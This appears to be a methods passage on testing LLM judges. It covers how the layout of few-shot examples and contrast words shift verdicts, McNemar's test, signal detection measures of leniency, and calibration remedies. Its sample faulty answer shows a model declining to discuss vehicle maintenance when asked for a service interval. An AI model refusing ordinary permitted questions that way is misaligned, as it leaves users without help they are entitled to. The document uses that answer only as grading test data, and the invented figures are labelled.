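The judge should grade the same answers with each set of examples, and about half of those answers should be faulty so that the test can detect both missed faults and false flags. The sets should differ only in whether the passing and failing explanations open alike and whether the failing ones contain a contrast word. The table gives four versions of the failing explanation from the earlier refusal prompt. The passing explanation is always "The question calls for a service interval. The answer gives one, in kilometres and in months."

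| | No contrast word | Contrast word |
|---|---|---|
| Matched layout | The question calls for a service interval. The answer declines to discuss maintenance and gives none. | The question calls for a service interval. The answer, however, declines to discuss maintenance and gives none. |
| Mismatched layout | On inspection, the question calls for a service interval. The answer declines to discuss maintenance and gives none. | On inspection, the question calls for a service interval. The answer, however, declines to discuss maintenance and gives none. |

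The ByteDance study changed both features at once, so its figures cannot separate them. With all four versions, the effect of layout is the average change in the share of flagged answers, $f$, when only the opening changes:

$$\text{layout effect}=\tfrac12\big[(f_{\text{mis, plain}}-f_{\text{mat, plain}})+(f_{\text{mis, contrast}}-f_{\text{mat, contrast}})\big].$$

Swapping the two features in the formula gives the effect of contrast words. If the two differences in the formula are far apart, the features interact. For example, an odd opening might matter only when a contrast word follows it. A fifth version that opens with "However" would be closest to the pattern Zhang and colleagues warn about, though it changes layout and wording together.

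Each part of the design removes a different rival explanation for a change in the verdicts.

| Part of the design | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| The same answers in every run | The answers changed, not the judge |
| The same reference labels | People relabelled some answers between runs, as probably happened in the ByteDance titles task |
| The same cases and facts in the examples | One version teaches the grading standard better |
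| The same order and label balance | The judge follows the most common or most recent verdict |
| Layout crossed with contrast words | The contrast words changed the verdicts, not the layout |
| Several draws of examples | One unusual set of cases is responsible |
| Repeated runs of the same prompt | The judge's verdicts vary at random |
| A run without examples | The matched examples shifted the verdicts, and the mismatched ones did not |

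Each draw of examples should appear in all four versions so that its peculiarities cancel out in the comparison. With 200 answers, five draws and two runs of each prompt, this takes 8,000 requests, plus 400 without examples.

The closest published precedent for this design uses a single worked case in the prompt. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three open models check correct solutions to mathematics problems, so every flag was a false alarm. In some runs, the prompt contained an earlier exchange in which the model had checked another solution and then responded to a request to repair it. In others, it contained an unrelated exchange of the same length, or no earlier exchange. The researchers used software tests to confirm that the text of the current task was identical in every condition.

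The earlier check lowered false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with the unrelated exchange, for all three models and all five wordings of the instructions. On one model, Ministral-3-14B, an exchange in which the model had found and fixed a real error lowered them by a further 5.6 points. If the model had simply tended to repeat its earlier verdict, false alarms would have risen. The experiment shows that one worked case can change how readily a model flags errors, though it did not vary layout.

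Their design includes several precautions that would also suit a test of layout:

- They sampled eight verdicts per solution at a temperature of 0.7. At a temperature of zero, a drop in the chance of a flag from 90% to 60% would usually leave the verdict unchanged and go unnoticed.
- They used five wordings because the results for parts of the exchange differed between them. With one wording alone, they would have drawn different conclusions about which part mattered.
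- They allowed for the fact that 465 solutions shared only 50 earlier exchanges. In the same way, 200 answers graded with five draws of examples do not amount to 1,000 independent results.

The design also needs a change that is sure to affect the judge, because finding no effect means little if nothing would have changed the verdicts. Mazaheri and Mazaheri excluded two candidate models that failed a test of whether explicit instructions changed their false-alarm rates. Another option is to loosen the rubric. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), this flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and at least 99% of the flips went from "unsafe" to "safe".

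### An invented case

The figures below are invented. A judge grades 200 answers, 100 of them faulty, once with matched examples and once with mismatched ones.

| Invented case | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers flagged, out of 100 | 85 | 60 |
| Sound answers flagged, out of 100 | 10 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 78.5% |
| Acceptance rate | 52.5% | 68.5% |

Suppose that 38 answers lose their flag under the mismatched examples and 6 gain one. The net loss of 32 matches the fall from 95 flags to 63. McNemar's test, used earlier on the ByteDance counts, needs only the verdicts that changed:

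$$\frac{(38-6)^2}{38+6}\approx 23.3.$$

This is far above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the imbalance. The formula does not use the 156 unchanged verdicts.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) uses a slightly more cautious version of the test, which subtracts one from the difference before squaring it and would give 21.8 here. The paper compares ways of reducing bias in five judges on the same 400 pairs of answers. Because it makes 20 comparisons, it also applies the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. A team that checks ten fault labels separately should make a similar correction.

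Detecting smaller effects takes more answers. If a change of layout altered 10 verdicts in 100, with a net shift of 5, a team would need roughly 310 answers for an 80% chance of a significant result.

McNemar's test shows whether the changes lean in one direction, but not how many verdicts the layout changed. The 44 changed verdicts are 22 per 100, and some of them would have changed anyway. Suppose that sending the matched prompt a second time changes 5 verdicts per 100. The excess due to the examples is then

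$$22-5=17\text{ per }100.$$

### Leniency and discrimination

A judge that misses more faults may have become more lenient or less able to tell good answers from bad ones. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each answer produces some evidence of a fault and that the judge flags the answer if this evidence exceeds a cut-off. It also assumes that the amount of evidence follows a bell curve for sound answers and another for faulty ones, and that the two curves overlap and have equal width.

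If $H$ is the share of faulty answers that the judge flags and $F$ the share of sound ones, then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[z(H)+z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. The first figure, $d'$, is the distance between the two curves, and a larger value means better discrimination. The criterion, $c$, gives the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A higher value means the judge needs more evidence before it flags an answer.

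| Invented case | $z(H)$ | $z(F)$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 1.04 | −1.28 | 2.32 | 0.12 |
| Mismatched | 0.25 | −1.88 | 2.13 | 0.81 |

The judge mainly became more lenient, since its criterion changed much more than $d'$ did. If only the criterion had changed, the judge would have flagged about 64 faulty answers and 2 sound ones, close to the actual 60 and 3. If only $d'$ had changed, it would have flagged about 83 and 12.

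A small loss of discrimination is still possible. If we ignore the pairing of the answers, the 95% interval is about −0.90 to 0.53 for the change in $d'$ and about 0.34 to 1.05 for the change in $c$. The interval for $d'$ is twice as wide because $d'$ is the difference between two uncertain quantities, while $c$ is half their sum.

Accuracy fell by nine points here because half of the answers were faulty. If only 5% had been faulty, the same flag rates would have raised accuracy from about 90% to 95%, because most answers would have been sound and the judge would have wrongly flagged fewer of them. The mismatched examples would look better on any set with fewer than about 22% faulty answers, including a set of only sound answers, where false flags fall from 10 to 3.

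Several recent experiments on judges and similar models found that the criterion moved while $d'$ hardly changed. Mazaheri and Mazaheri also ran their models on incorrect solutions and found a shift toward leniency in all 15 combinations of model and wording. After correction, the shift remained significant in 13 combinations, but the change in $d'$ was not significant in any. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses the same formulas to study when models refuse unsafe requests.

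Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, show how well accuracy can hide such a shift. They asked 14 judges whether answers to questions about images were correct, then added plausible explanations to the same answers. With a plain explanation, the judges rejected 12.7 percentage points fewer wrong answers and 10.7 points fewer correct ones. Their average accuracy fell by less than 2 points. (Cai and colleagues treat acceptance as the positive response, so in their figures a lower criterion means more leniency.)

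The criterion can also shift toward rejection. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models reviewed restaurant recommendations that came with accounts of how an assistant had checked them. As the accounts became more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, while two Claude Opus models barely changed. The five models together caught at least 99% of the errors throughout.

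These formulas fail if a judge flags none of the sound answers or all of the faulty ones, because $z$ is then infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to each count of flagged answers and 1 to each total.

### What correlation leaves out

In the invented case, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the reference labels falls from 0.75 to 0.61. The drop shows that the verdicts got worse, but not whether the judge now flags too many answers or too few. A judge that flagged 97 of the faulty answers and 40 of the sound ones would have the same correlation and the same accuracy (78.5%) as the mismatched judge, but it would flag 137 answers instead of 63.

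Shifting every score by the same amount leaves a rank correlation unchanged. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and a human rater each scored 20 pairs of code samples, with each pair showing the same code before and after a language model tidied it. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.77, and both nearly always preferred the tidied version. But the judge's scores implied an improvement 2.8 times as large as the human's did. With only one human rater, we can't tell which was closer to the truth.

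Judges with similar correlations can also differ greatly in leniency. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two small judges had rank correlations with people of 0.26 and 0.30, but one scored answers 23.0 points too high on average and the other 9.5. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that judges and people often ranked quality measures in the same order but differed in their absolute scores. A test of layout should therefore report the average signed change in scores, or the number of flags gained and lost, alongside any correlation.

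### Changed verdicts beyond chance

Judges often give the same response different ratings on repeated runs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) sampled ten ratings for each response at a temperature of 0.7, and about one in five, often more, differed from the judge's most common rating for that response. A count of verdicts that change with the formatting therefore needs a baseline from repeated runs of the same prompt.

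*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) introduced CALM, a set of tests for bias in judges. It measures a robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after an irrelevant change to the prompt. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, point out that this mixes bias with chance, and they add a correction. They send each original prompt twice to find the consistency rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same on repetition, and subtract:

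$$\text{excess}=\text{consistency rate}-\text{robustness rate}.$$

In the invented case, this is $0.95-0.78=0.17$, the same 17 per 100 as before. The measure can slightly understate the effect for an inconsistent judge, because a random change sometimes reverses a change that the prompt caused.

Lukassen and colleagues test whether an excess could be due to chance by shuffling the verdicts within each item. If the change to the prompt has no effect, it should not matter which verdict came from the repeated prompt and which from the altered one. They call a judge biased only if the whole 95% interval of the excess lies above 5 per 100, because a statistically significant effect can still be too small to matter. The judge in the invented case would count as biased, with an interval of roughly 10 to 24 per 100.

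One study compared seven language models as judges, each choosing the better of two answers. Five were from 2026: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash. On everyday user questions, these five repeated between 90.7% and 98.2% of their verdicts. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the least consistent of them, so noise alone could explain 9 changed verdicts in every 100 it gives.

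The newer judges showed almost no bias toward an answer's position. Swapping the two answers changed at most 6 of their verdicts per 100 beyond chance, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the older judges. But the newer judges reacted at least as strongly as the older ones to an emotional tone or a fake citation. All five judges also switched away from the better answer too often when the researchers padded it with extra words.

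Correcting for chance made a large difference in the comparison between these judges and typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. Decision models rarely change a verdict when the judgment is repeated. The typical decision model looked more robust than the typical 2026 judge in eight of eleven tests when measured by the raw robustness rate, but in only three when measured by the excess.

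The decision models' probabilities also shifted in cases where their verdicts did not. In four of the tests, the typical model kept its verdict but changed its probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of the prompts. If a judge gives its verdict directly, recording the probability of each label could reveal an effect of layout with fewer answers than recording only the verdicts.

The tests changed the graded answers or the instructions, not the few-shot examples, so they don't measure how strongly these judges react to the layout of those examples. Measuring that with the 8,400 requests in the crossed design would cost about $3 to $61, at the 2026 judges' rates of $0.31 to $7.28 per 1,000 verdicts. Long examples would raise the price.

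Vaugrante and Hagendorff also count changed verdicts, but they do not subtract the share that would change if the same prompt were run again. On average, 2.5% of verdicts changed with the level of detail in the prompt and 2.0% with the amount of reasoning. Since the amount of reasoning affected neither accuracy nor leniency, much of the 2.5% may also be noise. The shift toward strictness described earlier is better evidence that the prompts mattered.

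### Regression models of graders

A crossed experiment produces many verdicts on the same answers, and a regression can analyse them all together. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for language models used as graders, with regressions that predict each score from the grader, the system that wrote the answer, the question and combinations of these.

For scores, they assume that each answer has a position on a continuous hidden scale, which a series of cut-points divides into the scores that graders can give. If $\phi$ is the position and $c_j$ the cut-point above score $j$, then

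$$\operatorname{logit}P(\text{score}\le j)=c_j-\phi.$$

The logit of a probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the odds. A harsh grader shifts $\phi$ down for every answer, which makes low scores more likely.

The researchers' examples use simulated data, so they illustrate the method but provide no evidence about real judges. In one example, several human and automated graders agree less than chance would predict. When the researchers remove each grader's average harshness, agreement rises substantially. The graders had mostly agreed about which answers were better but used the scale differently, which the original agreement figure could not show.

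For flags in the layout experiment, a suitable model would be

$$\operatorname{logit}P(\text{flag})=\beta_0+\beta_1 F+\beta_2 L+\beta_3 W+\beta_4 LW+\beta_5 FL+u_{\text{answer}}+v_{\text{draw}}.$$

Here $F$ is 1 for a faulty answer, $L$ is 1 for a mismatched layout and $W$ is 1 if the failing examples contain contrast words. The term $u$ allows for some answers being flagged more often than others, and $v$ does the same for draws of examples. A change in leniency appears in $\beta_2$, and a change in discrimination, where layout affects faulty and sound answers differently, appears in $\beta_5$.

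In the invented case, the mismatched layout lowers the odds of a flag from 85:15 to 60:40 for faulty answers, a factor of 3.8, and from 10:90 to 3:97 for sound answers, a factor of 3.6. On the logit scale, these changes are −1.33 and −1.28. Without the terms for individual answers and draws, $\beta_2$ would be −1.28 and $\beta_5$ only −0.05, which again points to leniency. Dubois and colleagues mention −0.18 to 0.18 as a common range for effects too small to matter on this scale.

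The same equation can be extended to check whether the effect of layout varies between draws, but five draws will give only a rough estimate of this variation.

Researchers who study human examiners use a related approach, the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates how severe each rater is and how good each piece of work is. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to 17 open-weight judges and eight human raters who scored the same 1,600 news summaries. To test the effect of layout, a team could treat one judge as two raters, one given matched examples and the other mismatched examples, and compare their severity.

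### Methods against format sensitivity

If a judge is sensitive to layout, the simplest remedy is to give its examples a matched layout. Other methods try to make a model less sensitive to format in general. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared several of these methods on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They varied features such as capital letters, spacing and the style of answer options. For each task, they measured the spread, meaning the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of ten formats.

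The table shows how many of the eight models had a significantly smaller spread than with an ordinary prompt containing two examples.

| Method | How it works | Models improved |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Subtracts each label's average log-probability over a batch of items | 6 |
| Template ensembles | Averages each label's probability over several formats | 4 |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | Trains the model on the same content in different formats | 1 |

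Batch calibration also raised average accuracy for all eight models. It resembles contextual calibration but estimates the model's bias from real items instead of empty ones. Template ensembles lowered accuracy, because one poor format could distort the average. Fine-tuning made the models much more accurate but hardly less sensitive to format. Sensitivity-aware decoding, which penalises predictions that change when random tokens replace parts of the input, ranked last for prediction quality.

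Results varied more between formats when the models wrote their answers than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the permitted labels. This difference was largest for the two Gemma models.

The spread was much smaller for larger models. On ten of the tasks, it averaged 3.2 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On some tasks, however, the spread for the two larger models still reached 8 to 10 points. Taking a majority vote over several formats reduced their average spreads to 1.8 and 2.8 points without lowering accuracy.

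The examples in these experiments always had the same format as the item to be classified, and the format never differed between labels. The results therefore concern sensitivity to format in general, and the methods may work less well on examples with mismatched formats.

Batch calibration is risky for judges because it pushes their verdicts toward an even split. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one label account for 90% of the items, batch calibration ranked below the ordinary prompt. Many judges face a similar imbalance because most of the answers they grade are sound, so calibration could lead them to flag too many.

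Voting needs no access to probabilities, so it works with any judge, but it multiplies the number of judge calls by the number of prompts. It would also fail if every prompt contained the same shortcut. For example, if failing explanations open with "However" in every prompt, the errors will tend to be in the same direction and remain after the vote. A team could instead use "However" to open the failing explanations in half of the prompts and the passing explanations in the other half, so that the two biases might cancel out.
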